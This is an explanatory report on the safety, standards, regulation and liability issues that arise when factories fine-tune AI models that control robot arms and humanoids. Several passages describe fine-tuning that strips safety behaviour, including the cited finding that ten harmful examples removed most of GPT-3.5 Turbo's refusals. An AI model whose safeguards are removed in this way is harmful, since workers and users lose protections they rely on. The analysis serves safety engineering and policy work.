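An arm that moves 50% faster needs the scanner's field to extend about 80 centimetres further. If the integrator left the field at 1.90 metres, a person who walked in could meet an arm still moving at about 0.8 metres a second, even though the scanner and the stop had worked as designed. This assumes that a reaching hand and measurement errors had used up the margins.

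Fine-tuning can make the distance wrong if the integrator timed the arm under the released model and used that speed in the formula. If the integrator instead used a speed limit that a safety function enforces, the distance stays right whatever the model's weights, because the safety function stops the arm as soon as it exceeds the limit. This second method needs some extra floor space when the arm usually moves slower than the limit.

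Many cells slow the arm gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm's speed is v = s(d) × v_nom, where v_nom is its normal speed and d is the distance to the nearest person. The factor s(d) is 0 in the protective field, rises linearly across the warning field and is 1 beyond it. The arm still needs an absolute speed limit, because if fine-tuning raises its normal speed by 50%, it also moves 50% faster throughout the warning field.

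The table also shows that even at 25 centimetres a second, the arm needs 0.92 metres of separation from the worker, which is more than most people's reach. Separation monitoring can stop the arm before anyone gets to the bin, but with these numbers it can't allow a worker to put a hand into the bin while the arm is moving there. To allow that, the integrator needs an arm that limits its force on contact.

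The inputs also change over time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* lists heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In one of its examples, a measured gap of 2.0 metres is about 0.86 metres shorter than the day's conditions require.

### Performance levels

A correct distance is useless if the scanner or the stop fails. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions in five performance levels, from PL a, the lowest, to PL e. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 requires PL d for Class II robots and PL b for Class I. (A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels, and SIL 2 is its alternative to PL d.)

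The performance level (PL) depends on how much of the circuit is duplicated, how long its parts last before they fail dangerously, what share of those failures the system detects automatically, and whether a single cause could disable both channels. Together these factors give an expected rate of dangerous failures. PL d means fewer than one per million hours. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens reference design in which the emergency-stop button and safety controller together have an expected rate of about one dangerous failure per 170 million hours.

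ISO 13849-1 also offers a decision tree for choosing the level a function needs. The integrator judges whether the injury could be serious, whether exposure is frequent and whether the worker could avoid the harm. For a hand in the bin, the injury could be serious, and a few short reaches per shift can count as infrequent. The tree then leads to PL c if the worker could probably pull away and to PL d if not. An integrator that trusted the released model to approach slowly could therefore choose a stop one level too weak. Part 2 limits this choice with an annex of required levels for safety functions.

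The same scale shows why engineers keep a learned model out of the safety function. Suppose the integrator wanted to count the model's slowing for hands as a PL d function, and a worker reached into the bin ten times in an eight-hour shift. One failure in a million hours would then be about one in 1.25 million reaches. By the rule used for the dummy-hand test, the integrator would need 3.75 million trials without a failure. At 25 seconds each, these would take three years of continuous testing, and the integrator would have to repeat them after every round of fine-tuning.

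The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because failures per hour describe parts that wear out or break at random. A model that doesn't recognise a grey glove fails every time one appears, which engineers call a systematic failure. In ordinary software, they guard against such failures by writing a specification, then reviewing and testing the software against it. The bin-picking model has no specification of which hands it must recognise, only 200 recordings.

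Delay is another obstacle. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that a safety calculation has to use worst-case reaction times. These include the half-second when a model may be working without a new image. Adding 0.5 seconds to the reaction time in the example raises the distance from 1.90 to 3.20 metres, even if the model detects every hand.

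### AI inside a safety function

There is no general ban on AI in safety functions. The main guidance is ISO/IEC (2024), TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that provides information but does not set requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The bin-picking cell uses conventional safety functions around an AI-controlled arm. A camera system that used a neural network to find hands and trigger the stop would put AI inside the safety function and would need much more evidence.

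Several of the report's warnings apply well to fine-tuning. A model will be wrong about important cases that its training data leave out. Adding more data on common cases can make this worse by pulling the model away from rare but real situations, as 200 recordings without a hand might. Continued changes to a model also undermine earlier validation, because its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

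The report divides risk reduction into the same three steps as the bin-picking assessment: safe design, protective devices and information for users. It covers AI only in protective devices. Training an arm to move gently is closer to safe design, so the report gives an integrator no method for counting that training as risk reduction in a risk assessment.

ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a three-part successor to the original report. A technical specification can contain requirements, and Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* lists the first part as "Requirements". The second part will give guidance and the third examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. BSI records that the proposal for the series leaves the original report's scope unchanged, so the successor may not provide a method for safety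 tuning either.

### Do external safeguards make safety tuning unnecessary?

Many safety engineers would say that the model's behavior doesn't matter in a well-built cell, because an integrator can validate the protective stop but not the model. This is true for one hazard, the arm hitting a person, as long as the stop covers the arm's whole reach and a safety function enforces the speed used in the distance calculation. In such a cell, fine-tuning can remove the model's tendency to slow the arm near hands without making a collision more likely.

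However, a stop acts only on the arm. Suppose the parts come out of a furnace and the model, after fine-tuning, grips them less firmly. A part that slips from an arm moving at 1 metre a second, 1 metre above the floor, lands about 45 centimetres further on. At 2 metres a second, that distance is about 90 centimetres, which may take the part outside the area the integrator had protected. If the scanner stops the arm, a part that has already slipped will keep falling. The scanner also won't react if the hot part lands in a box of packing paper with nobody nearby.

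ISO 10218 covers some hazards from the loads a robot handles. ISO uses a hot metal bolt as its example of a small but harmful load, so a risk assessment should cover such loads. But Part 2 excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acids, and the integrator has to look to other rules for these.

Force limits let a person and an arm share a space by keeping any contact below the level that causes injury. They leave a different gap, because the integrator tests them with a particular tool and part. An arm that presses with 50 newtons through a blunt face of one square centimetre exerts a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre. If the tuned model holds the same part with a corner pointing outwards, and the corner has a tenth of the area, the same force produces ten times the pressure. The same problem arises if the model picks up a deburring tool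 instead of the soft gripper, and the force sensor will register nothing unusual.

Safeguards outside the model can deal with most of these cases once the integrator has thought of them. A tray under the arm's path catches dropped parts. A gripper that stays closed without power holds its part during a stop. A sensor in the tool changer can block any tool that the assessment didn't cover. But each safeguard addresses a hazard somebody foresaw, and a foundation model is attractive because it can take on new parts and tasks with little preparation. The wider the range of tasks, the more the integrator has to rely on the model to recognise what is hot, sharp or fragile.

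Protective stops also cost money. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes adjusting a scanner's fields to where people actually walk, and evaluates the result partly by cycle time and floor space. A robot whose model keeps it away from people will trigger fewer stops, so the factory has less reason to shrink the protective field or switch it off. Safety tuning can therefore support a protective stop even where the risk assessment doesn't count the tuning as reducing risk.

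### A robot that falls when it loses power

Everything so far assumes that a stopped robot is safe. When an arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes hold it still, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is standing still in balance, which requires power and working control software.

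A Unitree G1 humanoid moved a small cube between two stations in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beam, a safety controller sent a wireless command, and the robot stopped walking and stood still. If the wireless link failed, the robot also stood still, and a person had to reset the system before it could move again.

Ding and colleagues could use established methods to assess the chain up to the point where the stop command left the controller. The rest of the chain, in which the robot's own computer receives the command and keeps the robot upright, had no performance level because neither the computer nor the balancing software was built to a safety standard. For the same reason, they left the robot's own laser-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument and treated it only as an extra.

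This gap changes the argument about external safeguards, because although fine-tuning can't affect the stop in the bin-picking cell, it could change the behaviour that makes a stop safe in a humanoid whose learned model also controls balance. The researchers didn't test this, since the Siemens robot used its maker's walking software, which they didn't retrain. Developers already publish open models for humanoids, such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and a factory that fine-tunes one should find out whether its data can alter how the robot stands.

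Part 2 of ISO 10218 excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and ISO listed its consultation as open. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in 2028. ISO 25785-1 covers only the robots, and ISO plans a separate second part on integration, so integrators of humanoids will probably wait longer than robot makers for their own rules.

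China has a similar schedule. In August 2026, its industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including ones on testing and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Manufacturers are already designing humanoids to work close to people. Agility Robotics unveiled one in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) says it drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, so kneeling partly avoids the problem of staying upright, though the robot still has to kneel under control.

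### Where the model supplier is missing

Both parts of ISO 10218 list robot manufacturers, integrators, and health and safety bodies as the groups to which they are relevant. They also list groups that the resulting level of safety can affect, such as employers, workers and maintenance firms. Neither list includes companies that supply only a model. Part 2 mentions "suppliers" in general among those whose cooperation a safe robot cell depends on, but this does not amount to a duty to test a model or warn its users.

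The standards cover a model only as part of a product that someone other than its developer builds. If a robot maker ships an arm with a model built into its control, the maker has to consider the model under Part 1. If an integrator downloads the model and connects it to an arm, the model becomes part of the application under Part 2. In the bin-picking cell, the integrator is therefore responsible for the behaviour of a model that it didn't train and can't fully inspect.

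This arrangement works for ordinary components because integrators receive data about them. Under the 2025 edition of Part 1, a robot maker must describe each safety function in detail, including its performance level, its rate of dangerous failures and its response time. Integrators need these figures for their own calculations. Nothing comparable exists for a model, so the integrator may not learn whether hands appeared in the training data, at what distance the arm slowed in the provider's tests, or how much of that behaviour remained after a trial round of fine-tuning.

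An integrator that pays for a model can ask for this information in the contract, but one that downloads free weights has nobody to negotiate with. ISO 10218 also has no obvious clause that the integrator could use to press Noetra or NEDO for the information.

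## What does regulation require when a factory changes the model?

In the European Union, a factory that fine-tunes a robot model will almost never take on the legal duties of a model provider, but it can become the legal manufacturer of the whole robot cell. This follows from the AI Act, which governs AI models and systems, and the Machinery Regulation, which governs machines and applies from 20 January 2027. In Japan, South Korea, China and the United States, the duty to check a changed robot falls mainly on the employer, under workplace-safety laws whose basic duties predate foundation models. None of these laws appears to explicitly require a particular party to repeat a model's safety tests after fine-tuning.

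### Does a robot model count as general-purpose?

The AI Act places some duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Noetra's first release, a language model, will probably meet both conditions. The bin-picking model does not meet the second, whatever its size, because it outputs only movements.

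The Commission's test is a guide. The Act's own definition asks whether a model shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a VLA that runs many kinds of arm might meet that one day. Some popular robot models are also too small. OpenVLA's language part is Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. Engineers usually count six operations per parameter per token, which gives

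6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

or just under the threshold, before any robot training.

The AI Act gives states no special treatment as providers. Its definition of a provider, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes public authorities and covers models supplied free of charge, as long as the supply is part of a commercial activity. A research institute such as INSAIT might dispute that its releases are commercial. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. If FRONTia's models reached Europe, the name on the release would help determine whether NEDO or Noetra was the provider. When a consortium builds a model, the provider is typically the coordinator, according to the law firm Freshfields.

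FRONTia's models may reach Europe only inside Japanese robots. According to the news site PPC Land, a developer keeps its duties for a model that others build into products for the EU, unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If Noetra excluded that market and a Japanese robot maker still sold robots containing the model there, the robot maker would have to take on the model provider's duties.

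### What does an open licence excuse?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation, tell integrators what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source release excuses the provider from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

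The law waives the duty to provide the information an integrator most needs, but keeps two duties that mainly serve copyright holders. The model's three billion published parameters don't show how close a hand had to be before the arm slowed in the provider's tests, even though the waiver is usually justified on the grounds that anyone can inspect an open model.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must also let users access, use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, according to PPC Land, so a release for Japanese companies only would not qualify. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access counts as payment unless the purpose is strictly security. A provider that keeps a register of users so it can warn them about faults could therefore lose the exemption if the register is badly designed.

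### The one-third rule, worked for a small factory

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for fine-tuning at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that can't determine or estimate the computing used for the original model uses one-third of 10²³ floating-point operations as the threshold instead, or one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

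Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the bin-picking model did count as general-purpose and has 3 billion parameters. The integrator's 200 demonstrations contain about 300,000 moments. If two camera images and a short instruction make up 600 tokens, and the integrator goes through the data ten times, the model processes 1.8 billion tokens. The European Commission (2025) guidelines allow an estimate based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. By architecture, the fine-tuning takes

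6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The lowest possible threshold is 3.3 × 10²² operations, about a thousand times more than the factory's job requires. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the job in under four days, but would need more than ten years of continuous training to reach the threshold.

The Commission sensibly set the threshold high so that thousands of small firms wouldn't have to write documentation for models they had barely changed. But the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of how much safety tuning the change removes. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. And a robot arm that no longer slows down near people's hands hasn't become more general or more capable.

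Even a company that crossed the threshold would not have to test a robot arm. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, the company's obligations cover only the modification, so it would mostly have to document the new training.

### Article 25, and why it misses the robot cell

The AI Act's second set of rules, for high-risk AI systems, has no computing threshold. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the first provider did not plan for in its assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's safety requirements or alters the system's purpose. A factory could easily make such a change by fine-tuning the model on two hundred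 demonstrations.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 25 in ways that would help an integrator considerably. The original provider is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, it must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing and validation. Authorities can fine a provider that refuses.

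A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, which takes a single sentence in the terms of release. A separate rule requires suppliers of models and components to agree in writing on the help they will give, but it exempts those who publish components other than general-purpose models under an open-source licence. Under this rule, the publisher of an open VLA would have no obligation to the integrator, while the publisher of an open language model would have to sign an agreement.

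None of this applies to an ordinary robot cell, because the same regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists other EU product laws. Products covered by the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk rules directly, while only a few of the Act's articles apply to those in Section B. According to the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, a machine manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

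The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's text lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but it omits Article 25. Unless the Commission chooses to add something similar, the company that built the bin-picking cell could not demand that a model's provider disclose its known failure modes, although a company that builds surgical robots could.

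### When does new software make a factory a manufacturer?

Under the Machinery Regulation, an integrator that builds and sells a cell is its manufacturer, and so is a factory that builds one for its own use. The manufacturer must assess the risks, write the documentation and instructions, and declare that the cell meets the law before anyone uses it. Fine-tuning before that point is part of making the cell.

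The harder case is a factory that fine-tunes the model again a year later. It becomes the manufacturer if it makes a substantial modification, which the Machinery Regulation defines differently from the AI Act. All four of these conditions must hold:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
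4. The risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The answer depends mostly on the fourth condition. The table applies it to the bin-picking cell, assuming the integrator didn't plan for any fine-tuning.

| After fine-tuning, the arm | The cell now needs | Substantial modification? |
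|---|---|---|
| drops fewer parts and otherwise moves as before | Nothing | No |
| no longer slows near hands, but the protective stop never relied on that | Nothing | Probably not |
| moves 50% faster, and the existing scanner can cover the longer distance | A new setting in the scanner | Disputable |
| moves 50% faster, and the existing scanner can't cover the distance | A second scanner, connected to the safety controller | Yes |
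| sometimes drops hot parts further from the bin | A fixed tray under its path | Probably not, since a tray doesn't affect the safety controls |

In the fourth row, the factory has used about a thousandth of the computing that would make it a model provider. But it has become the manufacturer of the machine, or at least of the part that the change affects, and must declare on its sole responsibility that the machine or part is safe. It can't avoid this by leaving out the second scanner, because the duty applies whenever the risk calls for one.

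The integrator can prevent much of the uncertainty by planning for fine-tuning. For example, its instructions could allow new model weights as long as the gripper stays the same, the parts weigh no more than 2 kg and a safety function keeps the arm below one metre per second. If the factory stays within those limits, it makes a change the integrator foresaw, so the integrator remains the manufacturer. An integrator that doesn't want this responsibility will probably forbid fine-tuning, and then has to rely on the factory to comply.

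The Machinery Regulation doesn't require a test after every change to the model's weights. In practice, though, a factory can't tell whether a change has increased the risk without measuring how the arm now moves. EU law on work equipment explicitly requires employers to have a competent person inspect equipment after events that could make it unsafe, such as modification work. The employer is therefore responsible for checking a cell already in use, though the law leaves the choice of tests to the inspector.

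Official technical standards for AI in machines will take time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still carry out risk assessments using current technical standards, and should take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability. The science now includes published evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour.

### Which AI needs an outside assessor?

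Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer of an ordinary robot cell can assess it and declare it safe without outside help. But an independent assessment body has to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Read narrowly, the term covers only systems that keep learning while they work, which excludes the bin-picking model because its weights stay fixed until an engineer replaces them. A wider reading covers any system that learned its behaviour from data. The usual reasons for outside assessment, such as opacity and dependence on training data, apply equally to a network that has stopped learning.

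The dispute does not affect the bin-picking cell, because the cell's safety function contains no AI. If a neural network triggered the stop, the network would need an outside assessor under the wide reading, and a factory that retrained it would have to expect another assessment.

The AI requirements due in 2028 follow the same boundary. They will cover AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk. AI falls in that class only if it is a safety component (or is itself the machine) and the product needs an outside assessment. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component broadly, to include any component whose failure endangers people, so the model that moves the arm might qualify. But the model performs no safety function under the Machinery Regulation, so it needs no outside assessment and will probably fall outside the new requirements.

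Under the 2026 regulation, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people. Applying strict rules to these components concentrates effort on the parts that protect workers, but the definition gives providers an odd incentive. A provider that advertises that its model slows down for hands to protect workers is more likely to fall under the strict rules than one that presents the same behaviour as smooth operation or doesn't mention it.

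### Could a public provider be an open-source steward?

A public provider might fit the category of "open-source software steward" in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected products. A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. From December 2027, a steward must have a cybersecurity policy, handle vulnerabilities, cooperate with authorities and report certain incidents. It doesn't have to certify the software, and authorities can't fine it.

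A public institute could plausibly qualify if it maintained an open robot model for years, but not if it only published the weights, because it would then give no lasting support. Noetra would have difficulty qualifying if it limited its release to Japan, since open-source software must be free for anyone to use and pass on. Under the law, source code should also be openly shared, and it is unclear whether weights count as code. A provider that published its training program along with the weights would have a stronger case.

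The Cyber Resilience Act would not require even a willing steward to deal with the fault in the bin-picking cell, because it covers weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and nobody attacked the arm. The factory also has no manufacturer's duties under the Act if it modifies the model only for its own use, because those duties fall on people who make a modified product available on the market.

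### Outside the EU, the employer comes first

The table compares the rules on AI with the rules on machines and workplaces.

| Place | Who must test a fine-tuned robot model under the AI rules? | Who must check the changed robot under machine or workplace rules? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Nobody, for an ordinary robot cell | The employer, and any company that substantially modifies the cell |
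| Japan | Nobody, though a voluntary guide asks companies to decide who will | The employer |
| South Korea | Nobody | The employer |
| China | Nobody | The employer |
| United States | Nobody | The employer |

### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. It sets out national policy and contains a request that businesses cooperate with it, but no testing duties or fines. The detail is in voluntary guidance, mainly the *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) from the communications and industry ministries (MIC and METI), which has separate parts for AI developers and providers. The March 2026 version added passages on physical AI. One business can hold several of these roles at once, as the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) points out, so an integrator that fine-tunes a model and installs it should read both parts.

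The most relevant guidance for robots is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), a guide to evaluating the safety of AI robots. The institute drew its criteria from trials with a café delivery robot and remotely supervised delivery vehicles. The guide leaves VLAs and robot foundation models to later editions, so it doesn't yet cover the kind of model in the bin-picking cell.

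One of its criteria would nevertheless suit the cell well. Under it, companies should keep a version history for software, models and settings, and set out for every change to a specification or function what changed, when, what it affects and who is responsible for verifying it. That would have obliged the integrator and the factory to agree in advance on who tests new weights. The guide doesn't specify who that should be, and it leaves each business to carry out its own risk assessment.

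The institute's robotics group plans to include industrial robots that work alongside people in its next trials, according to a presentation, Yoshihiro Nakabo (2026), *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*. The group also wants to turn the division of responsibility into contract terms, operating rules and technical designs. Nakabo's reason is that AI can't take responsibility as people can, and the manufacturer can't control everything the AI does.

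The core document of NEDO's May 2026 safety guidelines contains little that applies to a model that moves a robot arm. It deals with AI that takes in images and text and answers mainly in text, according to PR Times' *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026). The document's three case studies cover image captions, the inspection of ageing infrastructure and social media moderation. Companies also decide for themselves whether to adopt it, according to the preface of AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026).

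At a workshop in August 2026, a group of Japanese specialists discussing robots for homes, kitchens and care work noted that there are no criteria for what such a robot may do, and no proper list of hazards. AIST's *フィジカルAIの品質管理* (2026), the group's report, gives the example of a plate that becomes sharp when it breaks. The group also asked who should take on the risks that remain outside the range in which a robot is known to be safe.

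Japan's workplace-safety law sets the binding rules. If touching an industrial robot in operation could injure a worker, the employer must put up a fence or take equivalent measures. Since 2013, the labour ministry has accepted that people and robots can share a space without a fence if a risk assessment shows that the danger is gone, or if the installation meets ISO's robot standards. These special rules do not cover robots whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less.

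Employers must also make an effort to reassess risks when they change equipment or working methods. New weights that alter an arm's speed or path very likely count as such a change. But a duty to make an effort is weaker than a duty to achieve a result, and an employer that doesn't know its integrator has updated the model won't think to reassess the risks. The consequences are more serious for a cell without a fence. If the risk assessment that justified removing the fence relied on the old weights, the employer may no longer be entitled to run the cell without one.

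### South Korea, China and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as health care, energy, transport and hiring, and for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. Factory robotics is not a listed field. The Act applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a factory that fine-tunes a model for its own production line is probably closer to a user, who has no such duties.

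Korean workplace rules are stricter. Employers must surround industrial robots with a fence at least 1.8 metres high, or use sensing devices where a fence won't fit, unless the labour ministry accepts that the robot meets Korean or international safety standards. They must also assess workplace risks. As in Japan, a factory that runs its robot cell without a fence depends on an assessment that fine-tuning may have made out of date.

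China regulates AI through separate measures. The Japan AI Safety Institute reports that a general AI law has been in China's annual legislative plans for three years running. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and expressly exclude companies that use the technology without offering such a service, so they don't cover a model that only runs a factory's robot arm. A national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses AI with a physical body but is only guidance. The humanoid standards that China's industry ministry proposed in August 2026 could eventually specify who tests a modified model.

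For now, China's Work Safety Law imposes the clearest duty. A business that adopts new technology or equipment must understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and train its workers. The law makes no exception for technology that came free from a state-backed institute. An employer that fine-tuned such a model and measured only parts per hour would find it hard to claim that it understood the modified model's safety characteristics.

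The United States has no federal AI law that covers the cell, and its standards institute, NIST, offers a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace-safety law, has no robot-specific standard either. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury.

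To use the clause against the factory, OSHA would have to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious harm and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. An arm that can hit a worker is a recognised hazard. It is less certain that the loss of learned caution counts as one, but NVIDIA's instruction to test further and the published warnings about retraining make it harder for an employer to claim it did not know of the hazard. The A3 robot standard is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence of what the industry knows.

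OSHA can sometimes cite an integrator as well. When several employers have staff at one site, it can cite the employer that created a hazard, even if the hazard endangers only other employers' workers. This could include an integrator whose engineer loads the new weights at the factory. OSHA has no comparable authority over a provider that published the weights from another country and has no staff at the site.

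## Who pays when a fine-tuned robot injures someone?

In the United States, the European Union and Japan, accident insurance usually pays an injured factory worker first, and the integrator is the company most likely to owe further compensation. A provider that gave the model's weights away is harder to hold liable in all three. No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by a robot running a fine-tuned model, so these answers are based on statutes, official guidance and cases about older machines.

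Suppose the fine-tuned arm in the bin-picking cell moves 50% faster and no longer slows for hands, but the integrator has not extended the scanner's field, which is about 80 centimetres too short for the new speed. A worker walks up and reaches in to free a jammed part. The protective stop works as the integrator set it, but it halts the arm too late to keep it from crushing the worker's fingers against the rim of the bin.

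### Insurance, fault and defects

Nearly every US state requires employers to carry workers' compensation insurance. It pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault, but normally nothing for pain and suffering. In return, the worker loses the right to sue the employer, except in narrow cases such as deliberate harm. A worker who wants more compensation has to sue somebody else, usually a company that supplied or built the machine.

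In 2015 a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts plant in Michigan. Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reports that regulators fined her employer $7,000 and that her husband sued five other companies. The employer was not a party to the lawsuit, according to Courthouse News Service's *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*. One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

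A worker who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. An integrator that never measured how fast the tuned arm moved would have a weak defense. In strict product liability, the worker must instead show that a defect in the product caused the injury, and the maker can be liable even if it was careful. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. To decide whether a design is defective, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

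In the bin-picking cell, a wider scanner field or an enforced speed limit would have prevented the injury at little cost. The worker can therefore make a strong case against the integrator without mentioning neural networks. The loss of safety tuning matters mainly when someone wants the model's provider to pay part of the damages.

The result is harsher for the worker if the factory fine-tuned the model and set up the cell itself. The worker generally can't sue the factory, even though it made the dangerous change, because it is the employer. The worker could still sue the robot maker or the model's provider, but both can argue that the factory caused the problem.

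### Two robot accidents in court

In 1986 W+M, a machinery maker, sold General Motors (GM) an automated loading system with gripper arms for a plant in New York State. GM later added a sliding gate to the safety fence but did not fit it with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the gate. In 1995 Thomas Jones, a tool setter, went behind the fence while the system was running, presumably through that gate. The gripper arms struck his head and pinned him against a pedestal.

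In *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), Jones sued W+M and several other companies and lost against all of them. New York's Appellate Division found that the system had met GM's specifications and was safe until GM modified it. Siemens, one of the companies W+M had hired for the wiring and programming, won because it had made only components and they weren't defective. The court also held that nobody has to warn of an open and obvious danger.

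Holbrook's case went further against Prodomax, the company in the integrator's position. Prodomax had turned robots from the Japanese maker FANUC into an assembly line with retractable walls between its zones. Workers were supposed to press a button outside each zone, which stopped the robots inside and raised the walls. Holbrook entered one zone and then climbed over a lowered wall into the next, which still had power, apparently to free a robot that had failed to pick up a part. Sensors there probably registered a full fixture as empty. A robot from a third zone reached in with a new part and crushed her head.

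Within hours, the line was reprogrammed so that opening one door stopped all the zones involved. Her husband argued that Prodomax should have programmed it that way from the start. Michigan caps damages in product cases, so he also argued that the control program was not a product, in order to bring an ordinary negligence claim. The US District Court for the Western District of Michigan rejected this second argument in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021). It held that the program was a product, or at least part of the line's design, so the negligence claim failed and the cap applied.

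The product claims against Prodomax survived. Under Michigan law, a maker isn't liable for misuse it couldn't reasonably foresee, but Prodomax had installed the walls partly to stop people climbing between zones. The judge did not decide whether the line was defective. FANUC had left the case by agreement three months earlier.

The integrator of the bin-picking cell would have the same difficulty as Prodomax. A proper risk assessment lists reaching into the bin as foreseeable misuse, so the integrator could hardly tell a court that it never expected this. Leaving it out of the assessment would weaken its position further, because clearing jams is an ordinary part of running such a cell.

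### Was the released model a sound component?

US courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5 of its part on products, a component supplier is liable if a defect in the component itself caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration produced the defect that caused the harm.

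A company that builds a component into its own product becomes liable for the component's defects, as the National Law Review's *How Far Is Too Far?* explains. The integrator therefore can't defeat the worker's claim by blaming the model, and can only try to make the model's provider pay a share.

The provider would argue that its model was not defective when released. It could cite Jones, or a later case in which the New York courts ruled for a component maker whose parts were not defective and had not contributed to the accident. The worker's best reply is that the model was defective from the start, because the provider published it for fine-tuning even though ordinary fine-tuning could erase its cautious behavior.

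An injured worker would struggle to name a better design that the provider should have used, because no one has shown how to keep a robot arm cautious after a factory fine-tunes its model. The worker could more easily argue that the provider should have warned integrators or published its safety test.

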